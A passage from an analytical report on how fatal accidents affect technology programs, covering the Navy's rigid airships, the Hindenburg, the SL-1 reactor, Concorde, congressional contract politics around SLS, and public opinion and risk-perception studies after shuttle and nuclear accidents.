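The committee recommended a replacement for the Akron and a new training ship. It argued that airships could warn of a surprise attack across the Pacific, and that the country's near-monopoly on helium gave its navy an advantage no other navy had. One member, Dow Harter, represented Akron, Ohio, where Goodyear-Zeppelin had built the Akron and the Macon.

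Two statements in the committee's report suggest that the program's position was weaker than this support implied. The committee wrote of the scouting airship that "It supplants nothing. It supplements all." It meant this as praise, but the fleet could do without a machine that only supplemented others. Five weeks after the crash, the Navy's General Board, a group of senior officers, had approved keeping the airships "to determine their usefulness", so the Navy was still experimenting with them after more than a decade.

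The Navy built neither of the ships that the committee recommended. The Macon entered service in June 1933, and engineers began strengthening its tail after a difficult flight the next year. They had not finished when a storm off California tore away the upper fin on February 12, 1935, according to the Naval Airship Association. The Macon lost gas, went out of control and settled into the sea. Rescuers saved 81 people, and two died.

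The day after the Macon crashed, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that he would not recommend money for more airships for the time being and warned people not to overstate the disaster's importance, according to *Vivid Stories*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. His own aviation commission had recommended building two more airships, according to another report there. Two weeks after the crash, the Navy removed the Macon from its list of ships (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Macon I (ZRS-5)*). The Durand Committee (1936), a group of scientific advisers, was still sending the Navy recommendations on airship policy the following January, but the Navy bought no more rigid airships and scrapped its last one, the Los Angeles, in 1939.

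The Navy's rigid airship program survived the loss of the Akron, which killed more than 70 people, but ended after the loss of the Macon, which killed two. By then the Navy had lost four of its five rigid airships, and the fifth was out of service. After most of the accidents in this report, the sponsor could continue with machines it already owned. NASA had three orbiters left after each shuttle disaster, and the Marines had hundreds of Ospreys. To continue after the Macon, the Navy would have had to ask Congress for a new ship during the Depression. The Akron had cost $5,358,000 and flown about 1,700 hours, which is more than $3,000 per flight hour, excluding fuel, crew and hangars.

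The Navy was also getting a better scout, a long-range flying boat called the PBY Catalina. The prototype first flew in March 1935, and the Navy ordered 60 that June. Tom Crouch, a curator at the Smithsonian, regards the airship as a transitional technology that airplanes overtook. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Akron and Macon’s Hail Mary Pass*, he said airships were the work of "a little band of true believers". The Navy did keep smaller airships without rigid frames and used them through the Second World War.

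Miller (2020), in *What About the Airship?*, thinks the main puzzle is why the Navy continued the program for so long. The airships had repeatedly failed to prove their military worth, and he finds that no single theory of military innovation explains both their survival and their end. Politics, rivalry between and within the services, and naval culture all helped start the program, and he argues that the same forces later worked against it. By his account, the Navy resumed the program after several accidents, as is usual, before finally stopping. A study ending in 1934 would therefore have counted it as a program that survived its accidents.

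### The Hindenburg and the missing helium

German passenger airships had a much better record. In 1933 the American committee noted that no passenger had ever died on a commercial Zeppelin. The Graf Zeppelin had flown around the world and was crossing the Atlantic regularly.

On May 6, 1937, the Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey. Hydrogen had leaked and mixed with air, and static electricity probably ignited it. The ship burned in about half a minute, killing 36 people, one of them on the ground. Newsreel cameras recorded the fire. Germany carried no paying passengers by airship after the accident.

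The known solution was to use helium instead of hydrogen. The Hindenburg's designers had originally planned to do so, but American law restricted helium exports. After the fire, Congress allowed sales for peaceful uses, and the Zeppelin company adapted its next ship to helium. But after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Harold Ickes, the American interior secretary, refused to release the gas because he feared that Germany would use it for war. The new ship flew with hydrogen and without passengers until August 1939. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had the remaining Zeppelins broken up for their metal in 1940.

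The accident probably ended the service only a few years early, though it looks more decisive than the loss of the Macon because the service had been working. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in June 1939, and the war would have stopped German airships three months later anyway. The Nazi government had used Zeppelins for propaganda but did not depend on them. Like Denmark after the Thule crash, the United States could block another country's program, which it did by withholding the helium that would have made the airships safe.

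### SL-1 and the Army's reactors

In the 1950s the US Army wanted small reactors to supply heat and electricity to remote bases, where fuel deliveries were slow and expensive. The SL-1, in the Idaho desert, was a prototype of reactors meant for Arctic radar stations. On the night of January 3, 1961, three military operators were preparing to restart it after a holiday shutdown.

A reactor produces power through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Control rods absorb neutrons, and the reaction stops when enough rods are inside the core. The operators had to lift the central rod about four inches by hand to reconnect it to its motor, but one of them pulled it out about 20 inches.

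A reactor's power normally changes slowly enough to control because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds after the atoms split. With the SL-1's central rod so far out, the neutrons released immediately were enough to sustain the reaction on their own. Power multiplied within thousandths of a second and reached roughly 20,000 megawatts in a reactor designed for three. Part of the fuel vaporized, and the water around it turned to steam, which drove the water above it against the lid. The vessel jumped about nine feet, and all three men died.

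Nobody established why the operator lifted the rod so far. The rods had been sticking, so he may have pulled hard on one that suddenly came free. The design was the more important fault, because it let one person start a runaway reaction by moving one rod. The Army abandoned that design, and reactor designers adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully removed.

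The wider Army program continued after the accident. Five of its eight reactors first ran after that, including one on a barge that supplied electricity in the Panama Canal Zone. In 1964 an economic analysis found that, over ten years, a truck-mounted reactor would cost about ten times as much as a similar diesel generator. The Army dropped that project in 1965 and closed its other reactors one by one, ending the program by about 1977.

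The SL-1 accident ended one reactor design because the Army had others, and its reactor program lasted another 16 years because the accident gave no reason to abandon the other designs. Diesel generators, which could do most of the same work more cheaply, did more to end the program than the three deaths did.

### Concorde's return and retirement

On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A tire burst, and a large piece of it struck the underside of the wing. The blow sent a pressure wave through a full fuel tank, which broke open from the inside. The leaking fuel caught fire, two engines lost power, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel. All 109 people aboard and four on the ground died.

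Air France grounded its Concordes immediately. British Airways kept flying its own until mid-August, when regulators prepared to withdraw the aircraft's certificate. Engineers then lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar-reinforced rubber, protected wiring near the wheels and fitted new tires that would break into much smaller pieces if they burst. British Airways spent about £17 million on the safety work. Both airlines resumed Concorde passenger flights on November 7, 2001.

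The repair had worked, but fewer people were buying expensive tickets. The September 11 attacks and an economic slowdown had reduced business travel, and ordinary airliners offered beds at a lower price, although they took about twice as long to cross the Atlantic. On April 10, 2003, British Airways and Air France announced Concorde's retirement. British Airways said its revenue was falling while maintenance costs were rising, and wrote off £84 million. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for supporting the aircraft, had told the airlines the old fleet would need a costly new maintenance program, and was unwilling to support a dozen aircraft indefinitely. Air France stopped flying Concorde at the end of May and British Airways in October.

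The accident probably hastened this decision. It kept Concorde out of service for 15 months, during which regular customers found other ways to travel, and it made an aging aircraft look less safe. But the airlines had paid for the repairs because they expected to keep flying Concorde for years. They changed their minds after the market fell, much as MacDonald had changed his in 1931. Britain and France had once treated Concorde as a matter of national standing, but by 2003 neither government would pay to keep it flying.

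### How the endings compare

| Program | Substitute | Sponsor's need | Cost trend | Who died | Time from accident to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British airships | Ships, and airplanes flying in stages | Faster travel within the empire | Yearly budget cut to £20,000 in the financial crisis | Crew, officials and other passengers | 11 months |
| US Navy rigid airships | Cruisers and carrier aircraft, with flying boats soon to follow | Ocean scouting, still on trial | Continuing would have required new ships | Crew and a few passengers, nearly all naval | 22 months from Akron to the loss of Macon; one day from that loss to Roosevelt's decision |
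| German passenger airships | Ocean liners, with airplanes two years away | Prestige and some revenue | Helium would have cost more than hydrogen | Passengers, crew and one ground worker | Passenger service ended at once |
| SL-1 design | The Army's other reactor designs | A prototype only | Repair not worth attempting | Three military operators | At once |
| Army reactor program | Diesel generators | Power for remote bases | Far above diesel | The same three operators | About 16 years |
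| Concorde | Ordinary airliners | Profit and prestige | Maintenance rising, revenue falling | Passengers, crew and four people on the ground | 39 months |

The substitute explanation fits these cases best, but it needs a qualification. Every program that ended had a substitute that could do at least part of its job, though often not as well. No airplane could match the R101's intended range in 1931, and none has matched Concorde's speed in passenger service since 2003. Their sponsors accepted slower service because they did not badly need anything faster. The lack of a substitute protects a program only if its sponsor cannot do without the job the program performs. The space shuttle's retirement also fits this qualified explanation, since the United States accepted years of relying on seats on Russian spacecraft once the space station was complete.

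The deaths explain little about which programs ended. The Navy's airship program ended even though nearly everyone who died on the Akron and Macon was serving in the Navy and had accepted the danger. Concorde returned to service after a crash that killed four people on the ground, who had accepted no such risk. Accident commissions did not decide the outcome either. Simon's inquiry found no inherent flaw in airships, and the congressional committee wanted more of them. A favorable finding allowed a sponsor to continue but could not make it fund the program.

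The evidence on money is more mixed. Legislators with airship jobs in their districts defended the work, as Wells did for Cardington. But few districts had such jobs, because one company in Ohio and one government works in England did most of the building. By contrast, the Osprey's makers later spread their contracts across 47 states.

The Akron and Macon come closest to a true counterexample, since the Navy's program had official backing before the accidents and ended because of them. They count even though the General Board still called them an experiment, because nuclear submarines and the Osprey were also unproven once, and the Navy and Marines kept those. The difference was that the airships had produced less for the money. Senior officers could describe what a scouting airship might do in a war, but after four losses they had one retired ship, and airplanes were improving every year.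 Military sponsorship gave the program time to prove itself, including almost two years after the Akron disaster, but the Navy lost its last active airship before the program could do so.

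## Contracts, jobs and votes in Congress

The Osprey had contractors in far more districts than the Navy's airships. Political scientists have tested for decades whether spreading work in this way keeps a program alive, and most have found a weaker effect than people in Washington often assume.

### How contracts protect a program

A program's sponsor and main contractor start spreading jobs across congressional districts early, often before anyone knows whether the machine will work. They have some freedom over where to place design and manufacturing jobs. A majority in the House takes 218 votes, so adding a supplier in a new district is more useful politically than adding a second one in a district that already has a supplier. The Osprey's makers built their supplier network while the aircraft was still a prototype.

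Each subcontractor has a reason to lobby. The owner of a small factory can approach the local representative as an employer of voters more convincingly than a big company's lobbyist can. The big companies hire people who already know Congress. The Center for Public Integrity described a study in which the top contractors with a stake in the nuclear arsenal had hired 137 lobbyists, including 57 former members of Congress and 39 former congressional staff.

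Members with a local stake also tend to join the committees that oversee the program. Machay and Steinberg point out in *NASA Funding in Congress* (2020) that the space subcommittees of both chambers had a disproportionate number of members from states with strong aerospace ties. Two Texans, Ted Cruz and Brian Babin, chaired those subcommittees at the time. In 2026 both chaired the full committees that write NASA's policy laws.

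Canceling a program hurts a few people immediately and helps everyone else very slightly. Ending a $2.6 billion program would save less than $8 a year per American, and hardly anyone would change their vote over that, but the workers who lose their jobs know exactly which decision was responsible. The government may also owe contractors money for breaking their contracts, which reduces the savings in the first year or two.

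### What the studies of votes found

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and Banks, 1991), the best-known book on the subject, examines how political incentives affect decisions to start, continue, redirect or end government technology programs. Its six case histories include the space shuttle, an American supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Congress can cancel a program despite its contracts. It stopped funding the airliner in 1971 and the main breeder project in 1983, though both had contractors to defend them and neither had killed anyone.

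Defense work is also more concentrated than the long lists of subcontractors suggest. *Congress and Defense Spending*, by Rundquist and Carsey, reports that ten states have received 75 percent of all defense contracts and spending since the Second World War. Those states have 20 of the 100 senators, so a program needs many votes from senators whose states get little of the money.

Most studies of weapons votes find no systematic link between how much defense money a district receives and how its member votes. Members' ideology and their view of what the country needs usually predict votes better. In *The American Warfare State*, Rebecca Thorpe argues that looking only at the amount of money hides part of the effect, because the important factor is how much the local economy relies on it. A factory with 500 jobs matters far more in a small county than in Los Angeles, even if both receive the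 same contract.

Local reliance on defense spending is a better measure, but it probably can't explain the largest majorities. Thorpe's *Appendix 5.2* includes a 1994 vote in which the House rejected, by 313 to 105, a proposal to cut less than 1 percent from a defense budget of $263.3 billion. A majority that large must have included many members with little local stake in defense.

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues*, a study of key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, raises a different objection, that earlier researchers counted only the benefits of supplying military goods and services and left out a state's economic stake in the wider aims of foreign policy. The study also found that the effect of ideology on votes changed greatly over the period. If so, even if ideology predicts votes well in one decade, that does not explain why a particular ideology favors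 military spending.

Machay and Steinberg provide the most direct test for space programs. They found only five House votes contested enough to reveal a pattern, because Congress passes most space bills almost unanimously or without a recorded vote.

| House vote | Result | Main dispute | NASA money at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA authorization, 1991 | 361–36 | A large cut to the planned space station | Yes |
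| NASA authorization, 1999 | 259–168 | Ending a satellite project and dividing the budget differently | Yes |
| Commercial launch law, 2004 | 269–120 | Safety of passengers and crews on private spacecraft | Very little |
| NASA authorization, 2010 | 304–118 | Government spaceflight or partial privatization | Yes |
| Commercial launch law, 2015 | 284–133 | Private ownership of resources from asteroids | Very little |

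They used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes vote from several characteristics at once:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of the characteristics, including whether the member's state had a NASA center, how important space companies were among its manufacturers, and how much NASA spent there per person. Machay and Steinberg concluded that local economic benefits can be an important influence on votes, particularly when a bill lacks broad support from both parties.

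Under this formula, a local contract can influence wavering members but does almost nothing to those whose party or convictions have already decided their vote. Suppose, for illustration, that a contract adds 0.5 to z. A member who was 50 percent likely to vote yes becomes 62 percent likely, but one who was 95 percent likely only reaches 97 percent.

Five votes are little evidence, and two of them had little to do with NASA's budget. The measures of jobs and spending also covered whole states, while House members represent districts. A NASA contract in Los Angeles gives a member from rural northern California little reason to vote for the agency.

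Machay and Steinberg also note that a dozen Republicans who had supported the space station under President George H. W. Bush voted against it under President Bill Clinton, while thirteen Democrats switched to supporting it. They take this as a sign that party matters less than money. It looks more like a sign of the opposite, since the president's party had changed and there is no obvious reason why local contracts would have shifted in the same way.

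However, floor votes may be a poor measure of local influence. Party discipline is strong in those votes, and a member who wants to protect a local factory can often do more by adding a sentence to a bill in committee.

### Do contracts create supporters?

Even a strong link between contracts and votes would not prove that the contracts won the votes. A state with many military families may elect a senator who favors a large military. The senator may then join a defense committee, and the Pentagon may send work to the state because the senator is already a reliable supporter.

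Carsey and Rundquist (1999), in *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress*, asked whether seats on defense committees bring contracts to a state or result from them. As the title indicates, they treat the influence as running both ways. Some older studies had found that committee seats and seniority had little effect on where military contracts went.

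If contracts create supporters in Congress, managers can protect a troubled program by adding suppliers in new districts. But adding suppliers will change few votes if most contracts go to the districts of members who already support the program.

Contractors are also much less effective when the military does not want the weapon. The Marines fought for the Osprey and kept it. But when President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, the Air Force did not lobby hard to keep it. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Air Force wanted new fighters and still had more than 500 B-52 bombers. Contractors got to build the B-1 only after Ronald Reagan became president and revived it.

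### The congressman and the Vandenberg pad

After the Challenger accident, Congressman Robert Lagomarsino tried to save the shuttle launch site at Vandenberg in California, near his offices in Santa Barbara and Santa Maria. He wrote to President Reagan on June 17, 1986, asking for a new orbiter to replace Challenger and for an orbiter dedicated to Vandenberg. In the letter, now in the Reagan Library, he warned of a Soviet lead in space, pointed out that the shuttle could carry crews into polar orbit only from Vandenberg, and called it "fool-hardy" to abandon the site, but he did not mention jobs.

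The White House replied ten days later. It agreed that the country needed a "vigorous space program" but also mentioned the "severe fiscal environment" and said nothing about Vandenberg. That summer Reagan approved the orbiter, but the Air Force put the launch site on hold.

Lagomarsino got the part of his request that NASA and the Pentagon also wanted. He was in a weak position to get the rest because he sat on the foreign affairs and interior committees, which did not pay for the site, and the Air Force, which had built it, wanted the savings. His local stake did not make up for losing the Air Force's support. One letter can't show how hard others lobbied, but the outcome fits the B-1 case.

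In a second exchange in the same file, Carroll Hubbard of Kentucky forwarded a constituent's letter about the risks of space missions but, unlike the congressman who argued for the launch site, added no opinion of his own. NASA sent the constituent a short version of the accident commission's report.

### A new rocket for the shuttle's contractors

The shuttle's contractors did much better in 2010. Congress largely accepted President Barack Obama's plan to cancel Constellation, NASA's delayed Moon program, but ordered the agency to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and to keep developing Constellation's Orion capsule.

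The law, printed in the U.S. Congress' *United States Statutes at Large, Volume 124*, also required NASA to build the rocket, where practicable, using the contracts, workforce and industrial base of the shuttle and Constellation. It listed liquid-fuel engines, the external tank and solid rocket motors, which together made up most of the shuttle apart from the orbiter. NASA also had to extend or modify existing contracts, partly to avoid paying to terminate them. Another section, now in the U.S. Code as *Retirement of Space Shuttle orbiters and transition of Space Shuttle program*, required NASA to help displaced workers retrain or find other jobs.

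That October, Rutherford reported in Defense Daily that companies were still working under contracts for Constellation, the old program, because Congress had not yet passed the spending bill to go with the new law.

Congress may have had reasons besides jobs for these instructions. It also asked NASA to study, with the Defense Department, how the change would affect American makers of rocket motors, including those that supply the military. The law does not record how many members were concerned about that effect rather than employment at home.

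Congress wanted the main parts of the SLS rocket to be operational by the end of 2016, but it did not fly until November 2022. The White House budget for fiscal 2027 calls SLS and Orion "grossly expensive and delayed". They flew together once between 2005 and 2025, and the budget puts their cost over that period, including ground systems, at nearly $65 billion.

In 2025 the White House proposed canceling both programs after two more flights, according to *Congress moves to reject bulk of White House's proposed NASA cuts*. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows planned SLS spending falling from $2 billion in 2026 to $600 million in 2028, and then to nothing. A Senate bill put off the cancellation. NASA's 2026 funding also included extra money that Congress had approved in a separate budget law the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

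The dispute continued through 2026. In January, House members drafted the House Science Committee's *NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), which includes a section titled "Reaffirmation of the Space Launch System". The committee approved the bill unanimously on February 4, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026).

House appropriators then backed $2.6 billion for the rocket, more than $1 billion above NASA's request, although about $1 billion of that came from the earlier budget law. *House appropriators approve spending bill that keeps NASA budget flat* reports that they also barred NASA from moving the money elsewhere "until a commercial alternative is proven" to do at least as well as SLS and Orion. This fits the substitute explanation, except that the rocket's defenders decide what counts as a substitute. The appropriations committee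 approved the bill along party lines on May 13, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* (2026), and it still had to pass the full House and Senate.

Contractors did lose some of the work, despite contracts worth billions of dollars. In late February, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, dropped the larger versions of SLS that the 2010 law had required. Within about a week, the Senate committee that had largely written that law left them out of its new bill, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). NASA's inspector general found that contracts for canceled Moon program hardware had reached $5.9 billion, as Dinner (2026) reported in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*.

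The basic rocket has survived so far, and NASA plans to use it to launch the crew of Artemis III in 2027 (Dinner, 2026, *'Full steam ahead'*). L3Harris delivered the mission's four RS-25 engines in July (SatNews, 2026, *L3Harris Delivers Four RS-25 Core Stage Engines to NASA*). The RS-25, which was the shuttle's main engine, is still in use 15 years after the last shuttle flight.

Isaacman attacked this kind of politics in an October speech. He promised to stop creating programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and to stop making concessions to "the lobby of suppliers" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He also described a close race with China to put astronauts on the Moon. NASA aims to land them in 2028, using a SpaceX or Blue Origin lander, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*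 (2026).

That race offers another plausible reason for the rocket's survival besides contracts, because members of Congress may sincerely doubt that a private replacement will be ready in time. If a private rocket proves itself and Congress still insists on SLS, the evidence that contracts are the main reason will be much stronger.

### Accidents and ordinary cancellation

Contracts seem to protect programs from cancellation in general, but there is little evidence that they protect them more after a fatal accident. Neither the Osprey nor SLS had had a fatal accident when an administration tried to cancel it to save money, and in both cases members of Congress had existing funding to defend.

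After a fatal accident, the program's sponsor usually wants to resume, so Congress has no cancellation to block. Machay and Steinberg's list of space legislation from 1989 to 2017 includes one item about the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia, a 2006 resolution congratulating NASA that passed without a recorded vote. There are hardly any recorded votes on resuming a program after an accident, so it is difficult to test whether contracts win support for doing so.

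Contracts could still influence officials before any vote. An official who expects Congress to restore a program has less reason to propose ending it, and this may have discouraged some people from questioning the shuttle in 1986. But contracts did not stop Bush from setting a retirement date for the shuttle after Columbia. The contractors also had less reason to fight that decision than their investment in the shuttle would suggest, because NASA soon made plans to use shuttle-type boosters in Constellation's rockets.

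## Opinion polls and risk studies: who dies and what the public accepts

Pollsters have asked the public whether a program should resume after a fatal accident, a question Congress has rarely voted on. After each shuttle disaster, about four in five Americans wanted the flights to continue.

### Polls after Challenger and Columbia

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge compiled decades of space polls for a chapter of Dick's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015). The table combines some of those polls with results from Gallup (2005).

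| Date | Pollster and sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after Challenger, 1986 | USA Today, 808 adults | What should happen if an investigation shows that a similar accident can be avoided? | Resume the original schedule 73%, cut back 16%, end the program 6% |
| February 20–25, 1986 | Los Angeles Times, 2,241 adults | Should the government spend $1.5 billion on a shuttle to replace Challenger? | Yes 52%, no 42% |
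| March 7–10, 1986 | Gallup, national sample | "In light of" the disaster that killed seven astronauts, should the US continue the shuttle program? | Yes 80%, no 17% |
| February 2, 2003 | Gallup, 462 adults | The same, about the loss of Columbia "yesterday" | Yes 82%, no 15% |
| February 6, 2003 | Harris, 1,003 adults | Is continuing the shuttle program worth the risk to human life? | Yes 71%, no 25% |
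| June 24–26, 2005 | Gallup, 1,009 adults | Should the US continue the shuttle program? (no mention of the disaster) | Yes 74%, no 21% |

People who wanted the program to continue did not necessarily want it to fly soon. In February 1986, 77.5 percent of the 1,255 adults in a Harris poll wanted no more flights until investigators knew what had gone wrong. In the summer of 2003, a Zogby poll found that a majority wanted the shuttle grounded until the government had redefined the space program, according to The Space Review's *The gaps in NASA's support*. Most people therefore wanted roughly what NASA did, which was to pause flights, make repairs and then resume flying.

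In a September 1986 Harris poll, about two thirds of respondents thought the space program was worth continuing at its current level, but only 37 percent would provide more money to overcome the loss of Challenger.

### Rallying, and questions that mention money

People can rally around an institution after it suffers a loss. The day after Columbia broke up, 45 percent of Americans rated NASA's work "excellent", according to Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003). The previous high since 1990 had been 26 percent, after John Glenn's return to space in 1998. By September 2003, after investigators had published their criticism of NASA, the figure was 12 percent. Some of the February jump came from the question's wording, because Gallup had asked people to look "beyond the tragedy".

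Wording also complicates the polls on NASA's budget. On February 2, 16 percent of respondents wanted to cut the space program's funding or end it. A week after the accident, Gallup put the figure at 24 percent, but this time interviewers had reminded people that their taxes pay for government spending. The figure was still 24 percent in August, with the same reminder. The reminder seems to explain the rise better than a fading rally in support, since opposition would probably have kept growing as the rally faded.

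A Gallup experiment in December 2003 shows the effect of cost more clearly. Gallup randomly divided respondents into two groups and asked both about a new program to send astronauts to the Moon. In one group, 53 percent favored it. In the other, where interviewers described the government as "spending billions of dollars" on the program, 67 percent opposed it.

Different wording can also make a change in opinion look larger than it was. In the summer of 2005, CBS News asked whether the shuttle was worth continuing "given the costs and risks involved in space exploration", and 59 percent of respondents said yes. The Japan Times' *He hops onto a shuttle jumps off to a media shuffle* (2005) compared this with the 74 percent in June's poll, which mentioned neither costs nor risks. A fairer comparison is with CBS's February 2003 poll, in which 75 percent said yes.

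That still leaves a fall of 16 points. CBS conducted the later poll while Discovery was in orbit, after foam had again broken off the tank during launch. People had begun to lose faith in the repairs even before that flight. According to Gallup's *Americans Express Confidence in NASA*, the share with a "great deal" of confidence that NASA could prevent another such accident was 38 percent after each disaster, but only 20 percent in June 2005. Doubts about the repairs may have done more lasting damage to support than the deaths did.

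### Support that was broad but shallow

The Moon program survived without majority support. In April 1967, ten weeks after the Apollo 1 fire, Harris asked 1,250 adults whether the space program was worth $4 billion a year. About a third said yes and more than half said no. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once in the 1960s, at the first landing in July 1969, when 53 percent did. Congress still protected Apollo's budget in 1967 while cutting the rest of NASA's.

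The shuttle was more popular, and most people consistently told pollsters it was a good investment. But many knew little about what they were supporting. Launius notes that in 1997 people guessed, on average, that NASA received 20 percent of the federal budget, when its actual share was less than 1 percent.

Jon Miller, who studies public attitudes toward science, surveyed the public for NASA a few years before the Challenger accident. *The New Demographics of Space* (Michaud, 1986) reports that Miller classed only about 10 percent of adults as both interested in space exploration and well informed about it. Almost half had little interest or knowledge, and even they favored continuing the program, though they ranked spending on space below health care and education. Such people may support further flights when polled but not mind much if flights stop, which would leave officials free to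 continue or halt them.

Miller later argued that Challenger was a greater shock than Columbia because most people had thought such an accident would never happen, according to WUSF's *Lessons Linger 25 Years After Challenger Tragedy* (2011). Polling supports his point about surprise, since 71 percent said after Columbia that they had expected another disaster sooner or later. Distress differed little, with 63 percent "deeply upset" after Challenger and 58 percent after Columbia, and the second poll had a margin of error of five points.

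### How many crashes are acceptable?

Gallup's *Support for Space Program Funding High by Historical Standards* reports what rate of fatal shuttle crashes 1,003 adults interviewed in August 2003 would accept to achieve the country's goals in space.

| Acceptable rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| One crash every 10 missions | 6% |
| One every 20 | 7% |
| One every 50 | 19% |
| One every 100 | 43% |
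| No crashes at all | 17% |
| No opinion | 8% |

The shuttle had crashed about once every 57 missions. Sixty percent of poll respondents chose a safety standard that it had failed to meet, yet most Americans wanted it to keep flying. They may have expected repairs to make it safer, or they may not have treated that standard as a real limit.

The poll also offered no option between one crash in 100 missions and none at all, such as one in 1,000, so the 43 percent probably includes many people who wanted a much safer spacecraft.

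### Nuclear power before and after 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island frightened people who, unlike shuttle astronauts, had not volunteered to take the risk. If consent matters a great deal, the public should have turned against nuclear power much more sharply than against the shuttle.

Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls taken by January 1980. In Harris polls on building more nuclear plants, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared when the Kemeny Commission reported in October, and stood at 12 points in January.

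Similarly small minorities wanted to abandon each technology after its accident. No more than 20 percent in any of the polls wanted to close every nuclear plant and build no more, and 17 percent wanted to end the shuttle program after Challenger. Opinion was more divided on expansion. Supporters of a replacement orbiter led by ten points, close to the 12-point lead for new reactors nine months after Three Mile Island. The questions and technologies differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

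The sponsors' decisions differed much more, with Washington buying another orbiter and utilities ordering no reactors. Hostile national opinion can't have started the collapse in reactor orders, because orders had almost ceased by October 1978, when supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Local opinion was already less favorable. In a Harris poll that month, 56 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 percent favored one, and those figures barely changed after the accident.

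Opposition to new plants also depended on the question's wording, varying by 40 points according to how much reassurance about safety it contained. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a moratorium until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better standards.

Opposition grew later, according to a longer series of Cambridge Reports polls in Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001). The polls show a divided public after Three Mile Island and a large majority against new plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants in the United States and 26 percent were in favor. Support before 1979 was weaker than Rosa suggests in describing the public as overwhelmingly supportive. A 1976 Cambridge Reports poll found 48 percent for more plants and 31 percent against, according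 to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that after the Three Mile Island accident, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, changed little in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, where it had been declining since 1977. Even so, 76 percent of the French thought the accident serious or catastrophic.

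American support for nuclear energy has since recovered. Gallup found the public split 49 to 49 percent on its use in 2019, and 61 percent in favor by March 2025. People remain warier of a plant nearby. In March 2026, 53 percent opposed one in their area and 45 percent favored it (Gallup 2026).

### Voluntary risk and dread

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use people's behavior, rather than their answers to pollsters, to work out what risks society accepts. *Social benefit versus technological risk* compared accidental deaths with the benefits of various activities, measuring risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefit as the money people spent on an activity or the income it brought them. Starr estimated that, for similar benefits, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such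 as living with electric power.

The figure of a thousand depends heavily on counting by the hour. Suppose that someone skis for 40 hours a year but is exposed to the risks of electric power for all 8,760. If skiing is a thousand times as dangerous per hour, the ratio over a whole year is:

1,000 × 40 / 8,760 ≈ 4.6

Starr's method also assumes that people approve of the risks they live with, but they may not know about a danger or be able to avoid it. Starr warned that authorities and dogma can influence what people accept when they have no choice. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

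In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable and familiar each risk was. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in their ratings. "Dread risk" covered dangers that were likely to be catastrophic and fatal and that people feared instinctively. "Unknown risk" covered dangers that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood.

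Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had hardly changed in 35 years, but voluntariness now contributed more to dread. Participants gave the least risky activity a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. Nuclear power averaged 64, second only to handguns. Motor vehicles averaged 50, even though they kill far more people than nuclear power does.

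The sample was small and the list did not include spaceflight, but the two dimensions help explain why people might judge a shuttle and a reactor differently. A shuttle accident is sudden and usually fatal, but it kills a small, known group of people. A reactor accident could harm many people through radiation they cannot see, sometimes years later, so people can dread a reactor even if it has killed nobody.

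### Soldiers' deaths and the prospect of success

Soldiers resemble the crews of strategic programs more than skiers do, because they take risks for a national purpose. The political scientist Scott Gartner ran six experiments on how soldiers' deaths affect support for war, published in 2008 as *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*. Some participants followed an imaginary military intervention as casualties were reported. Support fell when recent losses were high and when they were rising, because people took both as signs of how the mission was going.

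Adam Berinsky's *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007) reports a 2004 survey in which telling some respondents how many American soldiers had actually died in Iraq made no significant difference to their support for the war. This is compatible with the results for imaginary missions, because people judging those had little except the casualties to go on, while most Americans had already made up their minds about Iraq and often followed the leaders of their party.

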